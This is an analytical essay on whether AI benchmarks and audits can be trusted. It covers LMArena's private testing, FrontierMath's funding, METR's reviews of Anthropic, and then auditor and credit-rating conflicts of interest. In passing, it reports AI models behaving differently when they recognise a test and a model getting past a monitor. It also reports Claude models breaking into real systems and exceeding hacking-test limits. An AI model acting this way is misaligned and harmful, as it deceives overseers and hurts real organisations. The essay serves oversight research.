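| Singh and colleagues | LMArena | What the dispute turns on |
|---|---|---|
| Fully open-source models received only 8.9% of the data | Open models had 40.9% | Definitions: adding open-weight models raises the 8.9% to 38.6% |
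| Testing 10 variants can add about 100 points | The gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and it fades | Fact: Arena is much closer if luck is the only difference |
| Two copies of the same model scored 1052 and 1069 | Their margins of error overlap | Interpretation: both statements are true |
| A few favoured labs could test many variants | Any lab could, if Arena had capacity | Fact: mainly which labs knew |
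| Arena never stated its policy on multiple tests | It published its testing policy in March 2024 | Fact: the policy didn't mention multiple tests |
| Training on Arena's data can raise win rates by 112% | An AI judge decided the wins, using a fixed set of questions | Fact: still unresolved |
| Arena shows large labs' models too often | Visitors get a better experience from the best models | Policy |
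| Labs should have to publish every private score | Arena publishes scores only for models the public can use | Policy |

The 100-point figure comes from a simulation in which the researchers chose how much the variants differed, as Arena points out. The paper is also inconsistent about the figure, and elsewhere gives a gain of 50 points for 20 variants. With 50 identical variants and 3,000 votes each, the calculation above gives about 14 points, close to Arena's 11.

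The two identical copies, both of a Cohere model, scored 17 points apart, with four other models between them. Chance often produces a gap that size when the margins of error are around 20 points, so Arena is right that nothing went wrong with the measurement. But the same chance variation means a lab can expect a higher score if it enters a model twice and keeps the better result.

From May 2024, LMSYS (2024), which then ran the leaderboard, had a policy that let labs test an unreleased model anonymously and receive the result in private. LMSYS described the steps for one model and didn't say whether a lab could test 27 at once. In its reply, Arena promised to "explicitly state" that every lab could test several, which suggests that it hadn't done so before.

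Arena also says it helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in early 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. That is good evidence that it didn't turn smaller labs away when they asked. But according to Singh and colleagues, Cohere had never tested a model privately before this research, and it learned that others were testing several at once only after it complained to Arena in November 2024. Labs that already knew they could do this had an advantage, even if the option was open to everyone.

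The training dispute is harder to settle. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between the fixed test and Arena's real rankings, but it was measured on models that labs hadn't necessarily trained for the test. The AI judge may rate a model trained on such questions more highly than people would. The researchers could have checked this by entering all three copies in Arena.

### The Llama 4 model that people couldn't download

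In April 2025 Meta released its model Llama 4 Maverick, but Arena's leaderboard listed a different version, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". After users raised questions, Arena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta had customised this version "to optimize for human preference" and should have made that clearer. It also said Meta's reading of the rules was not what it expected from a lab. Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, added the downloadable version to the leaderboard, and promised to tighten its policy.

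Here, accurate votes could still mislead readers, who would assume that the score applied to the product they were about to use. The word "Experimental" hinted otherwise, but most readers would not understand the hint. Arena's rules at the time limited the leaderboard to models that outsiders could use, so Arena should arguably have caught the mismatch before listing the model.

The episode is also evidence about Arena's independence. Arena publicly criticised one of the largest labs during a launch, in the same month that Arena became a company. But it didn't begin selling evaluations until five months later, so the episode doesn't show how Arena would treat a large customer.

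### Where the money comes from

In 2024 LMSYS told users that Chatbot Arena was funded entirely by donations of money, cloud computing and model access, with "no strings attached". The founders incorporated in April 2025 and raised $100 million the following month, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). In September the company launched AI Evaluations, a service that sells labs and other businesses detailed analysis of how Arena's visitors rate their models. The Next Web reported that annualised revenue reached $30 million by December and $100 million by June 2026. In October 2026 Arena raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026).

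The share of Arena's revenue that comes from labs is not public. Felicis, an Arena investor, says the world's leading model developers use the service.

The data in *The Leaderboard Illusion* end in April 2025, before Arena charged fees for AI Evaluations, so those fees can't explain its findings. Arena was already letting labs hide their private scores, and showing large labs' models more often, when it was a research project. Even then, it depended on labs to supply models, and visitors came to try the newest ones. An operator can therefore be biased towards the parties it rates without taking a fee from them.

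Fees may make such habits harder to drop. Arena charges customers by the number of battles, votes and prompts they use, according to the research firm Sacra, so it earns more when labs test more. Singh and colleagues suggested limiting each lab to about three private variants at a time. A lab that wanted to test 27, with the same number of votes for each, would then use 89% fewer votes. If Arena charges for those tests, its income from them would fall by the same share.

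Favouring one customer would be a riskier way for Arena to make money. The labs watch the ranking closely, and a lab that suspected favouritism could stop paying and publish its evidence, much as Cohere did. Arena's scores are also relative, so it can't raise all its customers at once. But all the labs benefit from being able to keep a bad private score secret, and this hurts readers, who don't pay. I think the fees are more likely to lead to a rule that suits every customer than to a secret favour for one.

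Arena can also add rankings, which gives more labs a chance to come first. Its FAQ lists 13, from web development to video editing, and TBPN Digest's *LM Arena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation to become the neutral benchmark* (2026) describes plans for law and medicine. Adding rankings also has a legitimate purpose, since a lawyer doesn't need the model that is best at editing video.

Arena's most delicate addition came with the October 2026 funding, when it began ranking models on alignment, meaning roughly whether they behave as their users intend. According to IT之家, the ranking is based on whether a model does things the user didn't ask for, attributes statements or facts to the wrong source, or falsely says it has finished a task. In the preliminary results, several OpenAI models were near the top, Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth and Claude Fable was ninth.

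Those positions don't show whether the operator favoured OpenAI, because OpenAI's models may have behaved better. But the operator has more to decide in an alignment ranking than in one based on which answers users prefer. It has to define an unrequested action, for example, and choose how heavily to weigh one relative to a false claim of success. Small changes to those definitions or weights could reorder the labs even if the records stayed the same.

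### The rules in 2024 and 2026

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the policy dated 30 April 2026, is clearer than the one from May 2024, but it still lets labs keep private results private:

| | May 2024 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Several variants at once | Not mentioned | Open to every lab, if Arena has capacity |
| Length of a private test | Until the score settles or the lab withdraws | The same, with at least 1,000 votes for the score to settle |
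| Who sees the result | The lab | The lab |
| Score of a privately tested model after release | No special label | "Preliminary" until enough fresh votes arrive |
| Battles that include an unreleased model | No stated limit | At most 80% |
| Data for the lab | Up to 20% of the votes | Conversations, with no stated limit |
| Retired models | No promise of a list | Public list |

The "preliminary" label addresses luck, the best-founded statistical complaint, but it would work better with a specific vote threshold. In its 2025 reply, Arena promised to wait for 2,000 fresh votes when a lab had tested more than ten variants. The 2026 policy requires only "enough" votes and doesn't specify whether the lucky early votes still count once the label is removed.

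Arena also tightened the rules that failed with Maverick. A lab that wants a ranking before its model is generally available must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, an undated and apparently later policy, keeps the private-testing rules almost unchanged.

Arena hasn't adopted the recommendation that Singh and colleagues considered most urgent, to publish every private score. It also doesn't disclose how many variants a lab tested before the one on the leaderboard. Publishing that number alone would help, because readers could discount a score that was the best of 27 more heavily than one from a single test, and the lab wouldn't have to reveal anything else about its unreleased models.

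Neither version of the 2026 policy mentions payment. When LMArena announced an early round of funding, it promised to "always be a neutral, open, community-driven space", and it has since presented itself to businesses as independent of the labs. It supports these claims mostly by pointing to its procedures. The same rules apply to every lab, the code that calculates the ranking is public, and Arena logs changes to its method. Once a test of a public model starts, it can't be cancelled, even if a lab dislikes the early results.

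Those protections are useful, but they cover only the ranking, not the business side of Arena. The policies and the FAQ don't describe any separation between the staff who sell evaluations and the staff who run the leaderboard, like the one Yelp says it keeps between its salespeople and its operations. They also don't specify whether the private tests in the policy are the same ones Arena sells.

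### How to test for favour towards paying labs

*The Leaderboard Illusion* couldn't have detected favouritism towards paying labs, because no labs were paying Arena yet. In its policy, Arena invites anyone to audit the leaderboard but doesn't mention testing for this favouritism, so whether paying labs get better treatment is an open question.

After a lab starts paying Arena, its new models should do better on the leaderboard even if Arena is completely fair, because labs buy feedback to improve their models. Comparing a paying lab's score gains with those of labs that don't pay would therefore be a misleading test of Arena's neutrality.

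An investigator could avoid this problem by looking at models that a lab released before it became a customer. The feedback it bought later can't have improved them, at least if they are open-weight models that the lab can't quietly update. If their scores rose relative to those of similar models from labs that don't pay, Arena's treatment of them would be the likely cause. The investigator would need to know which labs pay and when they started, and would have to allow for changes in visitors' questions.

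A researcher could also test Arena's neutrality by examining changes to its ranking method, which it has logged since July 2025. For each change, the researcher could calculate scores from the same votes under the old and new methods and see who gained. A single change that helped a customer would mean little, but if ten changes in a row helped customers on average, and Arena had no other explanation, the pattern would be hard to attribute to chance.

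In an even cleaner test, two companies would submit identical copies of a model under different names, one as a customer and the other not, much as Cohere did with its two copies. Each copy would need about 19,000 votes for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point bias toward the customer. Cohere's copies had margins of error of around 20 points, so a test of that size would miss a small bias.

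None of these tests would catch every kind of favour. Arena discards votes that look suspicious, and only Arena can see whether it discards more of the votes against its customers. The recalculations also require outsiders to have every vote that Arena counts. In mid-2025 LMArena promised in its *Chatbot Arena Policy* to share 100% of these votes from July, without most of the conversations, so that anyone could reproduce the leaderboard. The April 2026 policy promises "a fraction" of the platform's data. This may be only a change of wording, since the votes are themselves a fraction of what Arena collects. But if Arena now chooses which votes to release, an outsider could reproduce the published scores from that selection and still not know whether the missing votes would change them.

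## How reliable are a lab's own tests and the testers it chooses?

Outsiders can collect battles from Arena, but they can't watch the tests a lab runs on its own computers. Those tests supply many of the scores in a system card, the document a lab publishes about a new model's abilities and risks. Labs also pay outsiders to write tests and invite them to check safety claims.

Three organisations feature in the best-documented cases. Epoch AI, a research institute, wrote a maths test called FrontierMath for OpenAI. METR, a non-profit that assesses dangerous abilities in AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's safety claims. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested Anthropic's models for hacking ability. The lab's control varies a good deal:

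| | Who chooses the test | Who sees the raw results | Who decides on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lab's own tests | The lab | The lab | The lab |
| FrontierMath | OpenAI commissioned it and Epoch AI wrote it | Whoever runs the test | Whoever runs the test |
| METR's October 2026 review | Anthropic chose the tests and METR judged its argument | Anthropic (METR saw only its internal report) | METR, unless Anthropic vetoed it |
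| METR's November 2026 assessment | METR | Anthropic, which shared extensive private data with METR | METR, but Anthropic could redact |
| AISI's hacking test | AISI | AISI, and later Anthropic | AISI published its own report |

### Choosing which scores to show

A lab can mislead readers by leaving out some of its scores, even if the ones it publishes are accurate. Suppose the lab's model and another model are equally good, and luck decides which comes out ahead on each of ten tests. The lab's model will lead on at least four of them 83% of the time. If the system card shows only four tests that the lab's model won, it will appear to be the better model.

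Test settings can also affect how models compare. Suppose a model has a 25% chance of solving each problem on each attempt. If the lab allows four independent attempts and counts any success, the model scores 68%. A rival that solves 40% on the first attempt is better, but looks worse on a chart that puts 40% next to 68%. A footnote may disclose the difference, and the lab may have had only the rival's published score.

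The clearest evidence that labs report scores selectively comes from Meta's private tests on Arena before it released Llama 4. This case doesn't show how common selective reporting is in system cards, because outsiders can't count the tests a lab ran but left out.

An investigator could list every test a lab reported for its last model, see which ones are missing for the new model, and run them. If the new model did worse on the missing tests than on the others, the lab would need to explain why it left them out. It might have a good reason, since labs also drop tests that have become too easy to tell models apart. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of that document, notes that Anthropic's best tests of whether AI can automate research have become too easy in this way.

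### Who had the answers to FrontierMath?

In November 2024, Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. The next month, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25%, compared with 2% for earlier models. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that the public learned only then that OpenAI had paid for the test.

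Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later set out the terms. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them, and has the solutions to all but 50. Epoch AI may test any model on them and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. Epoch AI also needed permission to name OpenAI as the funder. It asked before the November launch but got an answer only in time for the o3 announcement.

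Many of the mathematicians didn't know that an AI company was paying, although the agreement allowed Epoch AI to tell them. A contractor complained in an online post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that most contributors had expected the questions and answers to stay fully private. Epoch AI accepted that it should have been more open and promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they took part.

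A lab that has the solutions could train a model on them. Epoch AI said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI wouldn't. But a lab can also gain from the solutions without training on them, by scoring several versions of a model and keeping the best one.

The 50 held-back solutions are a weak safeguard against both. Suppose a model gets 25% on the other 250 problems. Without unfair help, it would get 12 or 13 of the 50 right on average, but luck could easily produce anything from 6 to 19. Leaked answers that raised the main score by five points would therefore usually go unnoticed. Epoch AI was also still finalising this set when it published the terms, so it couldn't have used it to check the December score beforehand.

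Epoch AI later measured a lower score for o3 than OpenAI had announced. The gap is poor evidence of leaked answers, because a model that had memorised solutions would do well whoever tested it. A lab can get a higher score honestly by giving the model more computing time, using a different selection of problems, or testing a different version from the one it later sells. Buyers can still be misled if they assume the announced score applies to the product.

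OpenAI went on to commission harder problems, so Epoch AI had an incentive to keep it as a customer. Epoch AI also had other backers, including the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. It lists about $48 million in grants from Coefficient Giving since 2022, nearly half of it from October 2026.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

One section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the danger from misalignment, which here means a model acting on aims its developers didn't intend. Anthropic argues that its models probably lack strong hidden abilities, that the misalignment it knows about is unlikely to do great harm, and that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It adds that its safeguards would probably limit much of the remaining danger. It rated the risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

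Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), examined that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. Their main reason for agreeing will weaken as models improve. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

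METR's reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". The internal version included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one, and these led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have withheld the examples because an account of how a model got past a monitor could help somebody else do it.

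Another weakness of Anthropic's tests is that a model may behave well because it has noticed that it is being tested, and a reviewer of the results can't correct for this. METR (2026) raised this problem in March when it reviewed a report on Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic's August report lists it as a limitation. Suppose a model does something harmful in 5% of real situations, but recognises four out of five tests and behaves perfectly in those. The lab will measure a rate of 1%, and anyone who relies on its figures will get the same result.

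METR had much more access for its next project, on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Readers can't check much of the reasoning, and in November METR had to ask them to trust it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers. Anthropic had cut nothing from METR's October review, for which METR had seen little.

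### How independent is METR?

Anthropic could veto the October review. It didn't block the unfavourable verdict, and METR made only minor changes after hearing its comments. But a veto can distort the public record even if a lab seldom uses it. If a reviewer writes ten reviews, four of them unfavourable, and the lab blocks two of those four, then two of the eight published reviews are unfavourable, or 25% instead of 40%. The November terms were better in this respect, because METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

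A lab can also refuse a review. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the danger from AI agents inside those companies. A lab that expected to do badly could have declined to take part.

METR raises its money from donors, and in August 2026 it announced about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months. It can therefore survive without fees from Anthropic, but it can't do this work without Anthropic's permission. Anthropic supplied more material for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), including redacted and unredacted drafts, than METR had in October 2026.

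In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replies that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a building that hosts some of them.

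METR's criticisms suggest that those ties haven't silenced it. Before the October review, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) had faulted Anthropic's February report for overlooking that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. Milder pressure could still affect how strongly METR words its conclusions. To find out, somebody would have to give the same evidence to a reviewer without those ties and compare the verdicts.

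Even that comparison would be hard to interpret. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A lab's training may have taught its model only to do well on alignment tests. METR has to judge both Anthropic's evidence and what would count as enough evidence, whereas an accountant can check a company's books against agreed rules.

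### What safety staff say about pressure

David Robinson, who led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in October 2026 after three and a half years at the company. He wrote in an Atlantic essay that AI companies aren't being "nearly careful enough", according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports that he argued that releasing products and then fixing what goes wrong "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are growing. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

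Robinson was well placed to see how OpenAI prepared its reports. According to the press, he criticized the company for moving too fast but didn't accuse it of hiding results. His account is good evidence that some senior staff felt under pressure, but we can't learn from it how many tests OpenAI cut short or whether any published score was wrong.

An earlier complaint bears more directly on selective reporting. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that the company's communications and lobbying staff increasingly influenced what the company considered appropriate to publish. He also described a "chilling effect" on colleagues who wanted to publish research on AI's risks. OpenAI didn't respond to Fortune's request for comment. If Kokotajlo was right, researchers may never have written up some unwelcome findings.

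Others have left too. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) names Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. The Next Web links Heidecke's exit to a merger of safety with research. But people leave jobs for many reasons, and those who leave angry are more likely to write essays than contented colleagues who stay. Others who stay may have concerns but keep quiet to protect their jobs.

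OpenAI's recent conduct lends its reply some support. The News International reports that in the weeks before Robinson's essay, the company cancelled its latest model because of safety problems it had found in testing, and stopped training its most advanced models. OpenAI had promised after the GPT-4o episode to block launches over bad behaviour, and in this case its own tests apparently led it to do so.

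### The case for letting labs test themselves

Labs know how they trained their models, and they can test versions that nobody else has. Outside testers who get access before a release often have little time or information. Before Claude Mythos 5 launched, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, hoping to set a quick upper limit on the model's abilities, but the model did too well for the tasks to provide one. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, relying partly on a small amount of further evidence from Anthropic.

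Labs also have more records than most outsiders could handle. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff gathering material for METR then came across transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged by the first scan and found nothing else as serious.

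Only Anthropic could easily have run that search, but it found the gap in its first search because it was preparing to show the records to someone else. Anthropic also relied on Claude to judge Claude's behaviour, and a blind spot in the model could have caused the search to miss a fifth case.

Labs do publish findings that embarrass them. Anthropic concluded that the models in these incidents had acted recklessly and were misaligned. In its August risk report, the company disclosed a gap in one of its safety filters that it had missed for eleven months. The commentator Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, highlights other admissions, including a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources.

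Such disclosures are better evidence of candour when the lab could have kept quiet. AISI reported in August 2026 that Mythos 5 had gone beyond the limits of its hacking test in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared in October, when the main facts were already public. The break-ins that Anthropic discovered on its own might also have become public, since it had to tell the victims. Its disclosure of the filter gap is stronger evidence of candour, because an outsider would probably never have discovered the gap.

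Anthropic was less frank with lawmakers. It wrote to Congress that the break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" that had connected the tests to the internet, rather than as evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked the letter back. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin, an AI-safety advocate, that includes the letter. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the letter better but defended the company's record of making commercially costly decisions for safety.

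One letter could be a drafting mistake, but an investigator could check for a pattern by comparing what labs tell researchers, customers, investors and lawmakers about the same incidents. If labs consistently gave milder accounts to the audiences with the most power over their income, carelessness would be an unlikely explanation.

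## Do auditors report honestly when the audited firm pays them?

Most audited firms choose and pay their own auditors, much as AI labs choose who tests their models. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues wrote that they knew of no market that worked differently. They therefore helped the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat create one, and compared it with the old system in a two-year experiment.

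### How Gujarat's plants bought their audits

Gujarat's High Court set up the old system in 1996. Each plant likely to pollute heavily had to hire an auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases, and report the results to the regulator. The safeguards looked strict. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, an audit firm couldn't work for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

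But plants were paying too little for honest audits. An average audit cost them about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), while collecting and analysing the samples properly would have cost around 40,000 at a textile factory, the most common type of plant in the study. Many auditors were therefore probably skipping some measurements. A plant that wanted a clean report could shop around for an auditor who would supply one, and that auditor could charge a low price because the report didn't depend on the samples.

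### What the experiment changed

The experiment covered 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose 233 of them for a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
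- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later. These second measurements are called back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

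Each auditor files many readings, so a 20% chance of a back-check on each one is a substantial threat to an auditor who invents them. If the back-checks are independent, there is an 89% chance that the colleges will repeat at least one of ten invented readings.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took back-checks at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. Across all the pollutants, the results were roughly as follows:

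| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to back-checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Difference | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The new system therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

Under the old system, auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just below the legal limit. For particles in chimney gas, auditors put 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the colleges found only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. An auditor inventing a reading would have reason to choose one in that range, because it is legal without being remarkably good. The new system reduced the clustering, but auditors still put 39% of plants in that range, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

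Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, including 15 of the 34 firms active in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal when working under the new system, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

### Did the plants pollute less?

About six months after the last audit visits, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, mostly because waste water was cleaner. Part of this difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the old-system group. Capping the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though those plants had a record of violations and their readings were probably genuine.

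The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The dirtiest plants had cut their pollution the most, but usually not by enough to meet the limit.

The regulator's penalties explain this. When its own inspectors found a reading up to 1.5 times the limit, the regulator threatened to close the plant or cut off its power less than 10% of the time, compared with more than 70% for readings over ten times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest audit and little reason to change.

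Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the new system at $1,300 per plant and the benefit from lower pollution at $7,300. Those figures rest on strong assumptions and an incomplete estimate of what the plants spent on reducing pollution.

### Which change made the difference?

The experiment tested all the changes together because 473 plants were too few to test each one separately. The results therefore provide some evidence about how much each change contributed, but can't establish it.

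When pay for accuracy began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported at new-system plants rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system. This suggests the bonus mattered, though other changes at those plants at the same time could have had the same effect. The evidence for back-checks is weaker. Once the colleges started visiting plants under the old system, audit firms that had recently had a client back-checked reported more accurately at those plants too.

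Higher pay alone probably wouldn't have achieved much. An auditor who expects no checks can keep the extra money, or pass some of it back to the plant, and continue inventing numbers. Back-checks would be weaker if plants chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. Assigning auditors at random doesn't help if the fee doesn't cover the samples.

As far as anyone knows, the back-checkers were honest for two years. Duflo and colleagues warn that auditors might begin colluding with the back-checkers over a longer period.

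### Shopping for a credit rating

Credit-rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest. A company or bank that issues a bond usually chooses the agency and pays for the rating, and a better rating lets it borrow more cheaply. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models when an agency would give a bad bond a good rating.

In the model, an agency examines a bond and reaches a private judgement, which is correct with probability $e$. The issuer sees the proposed rating and pays the fee only if it wants the rating published, so the agency earns nothing from a bad one. If the agency calls a bond good after privately judging it bad, investors find out only if the bond defaults. They then ignore the agency's ratings, which costs it future profits worth $\rho$. A bad bond defaults with probability $p$, and a good one never does. The agency therefore inflates its rating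 when

$$\text{fee} > e \times p \times \rho$$

Suppose the agency's judgements are right 80% of the time, bad bonds default 25% of the time, and its future profits are worth $5 million. The expected cost of lying is $1 million, so an agency charging $600,000 will be honest. If a boom reduces the default rate of bad bonds to 10%, the expected cost falls to $400,000, and the same agency will lie.

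The fee depends on how many investors take ratings at face value. Sophisticated investors know the agency's incentives and aren't fooled by an inflated rating, so an issuer will pay for one only if enough other investors trust it. A pension fund manager might trust ratings because checking a complicated bond is expensive and the manager's pay hardly depends on how the bond performs.

Issuers can also mislead investors even when every agency is honest. If each agency is right 80% of the time, a bad bond has a 20% chance of a good rating from one agency. If the issuer asks two agencies that make independent mistakes, the chance of at least one good rating is 36%, and with three it is 49%. The issuer then publishes only the good ratings. Brian Clarkson, then president of Moody's, admitted that "there is a lot of rating shopping that goes on".

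More competition can therefore make ratings less useful. In the model, two honest agencies serve the market worse than one, because shopping wastes the extra information, but they still serve it better than one agency that lies. These results assume that a fairly large share of investors are trusting, since nobody gains from shopping if every investor understands what an unpublished rating means.

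Bolton and colleagues consider two remedies. Making issuers pay before they see the rating removes the agency's reason to lie, but an issuer can still hide a bad result. Making agencies publish every rating an issuer has paid for prevents that too. (Arena, which sells evaluations to the labs it ranks, doesn't publish the scores from the labs' private tests.) However, an agency paid in advance has less reason to work carefully, so somebody also has to check its methods.

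Some evidence suggests that rating agencies had better information than their published ratings reflected. A study by Griffin and Tang, which Duflo and colleagues cite, compared two teams at one agency that rated complex bundles of debt. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the business-oriented team that issued them, and the size of the gap between their ratings predicted later downgrades. Because both teams worked for the same agency, a general lack of expertise is an unlikely explanation for the less accurate ratings.

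### Are ratings worse when the issuer pays?

S&P's ratings rose after it began charging bond issuers in 1974. Jiang and colleagues estimate that the average rise cut the interest rate on a bond by about a tenth of a percentage point, saving the issuer $51,000 a year, or more than $222,000 in 2010 dollars. Issuers therefore had good reason to care which agency they hired.

*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* argues instead that the higher ratings may be justified, because an issuer may share unpublished information with an agency it pays. The study found that companies with more optimistic issuer-paid ratings later earned higher profits. Where issuer-paid and investor-paid agencies disagreed, dealers also left a smaller gap between their buying and selling prices, which suggests that traders were less worried about hidden information.

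Both findings could be right. An agency could rank bonds more accurately than before and still rate some too generously. Investors who compare bonds would benefit from the better ranking, but if a fund may buy only bonds above a certain grade, generous ratings could let it buy riskier ones. S&P's ratings also rose only for bonds where S&P or the issuer had more to gain. The information argument could account for this if the issuers with the most at stake also shared the most information, but a desire to please those issuers would produce the same pattern.

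Making investors pay doesn't guarantee honest ratings either. Someone who owns a bond would like its rating to rise, while someone about to buy it would prefer a lower rating because that lowers the price. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) summarises research in which participants' ratings leaned towards the paying client's position. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who might notice it.

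American life insurers, for example, must hold more capital against bonds with lower ratings, so a high rating saves them money even if the bond is risky. Many now use private ratings, which the agency gives only to the client. *Market Knows Best* (Drexler and Polacek, 2026) reports that insurers' holdings of privately rated bonds grew tenfold after regulators proposed new capital charges in 2017, reaching $478 billion in 2025.

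The insurers facing the largest increases in capital charges turned to private ratings more than other insurers did. This suggests that keeping sensitive information confidential, the reason insurers give for using private ratings, isn't their only reason. Judging by later defaults, private ratings were about one step too high on a 20-step scale, and about three steps too high among bonds rated as relatively safe.

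Buyers also demanded an extra 1.26 percentage points of yield on privately rated bonds. Drexler and Polacek warn against treating all of that extra yield as evidence of inflated ratings, because privately rated bonds are harder to resell and ratings aren't meant to measure how easily a bond can be resold.

In June 2026, Bloomberg's *Inflated ‘Private’ Ratings Mask Credit Risk, Columbia Study Says* reported that Columbia Business School researchers had also found that private ratings systematically understate risk. The rating agency KBRA disputes the study, according to Insurance Business' *KBRA disputes findings of Columbia private-credit risk paper*. Drexler and Polacek's comparison of insurers makes an innocent explanation less likely, because the use of private ratings grew most where the incentive was strongest.

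The insurers' case shows that what the payer wants matters more than who pays. Bond investors in the early 1970s presumably wanted to know which companies might default, and S&P was stricter when those investors were its customers. Insurers under the new rules had a reason to want a high number.

### What changed after the financial crisis

After many highly rated mortgage securities failed in 2007 and 2008, New York's attorney general reached a three-year agreement with the three main credit rating agencies. According to Bolton and colleagues, it required issuers of complex securities to pay the agency before it began its analysis, whatever rating it then gave.

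Congress considered a more radical change in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The Act required the markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), to study a system that would stop issuers from choosing who first rated their complex securities, according to an SEC document. The SEC then had to create such a system if it judged this necessary or appropriate. The system would have resembled the random assignment in Gujarat. The SEC's December 2012 report compared it with two alternatives and recommended a roundtable discussion as the next step, according to the law firm Orrick.

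Issuers still pay for most ratings. A staff report from the regulator, SEC (2025), describes rules that mostly try to manage the resulting conflict of interest:

- People who help decide a rating can't take part in sales or marketing, and can't own the securities of the company they are rating.
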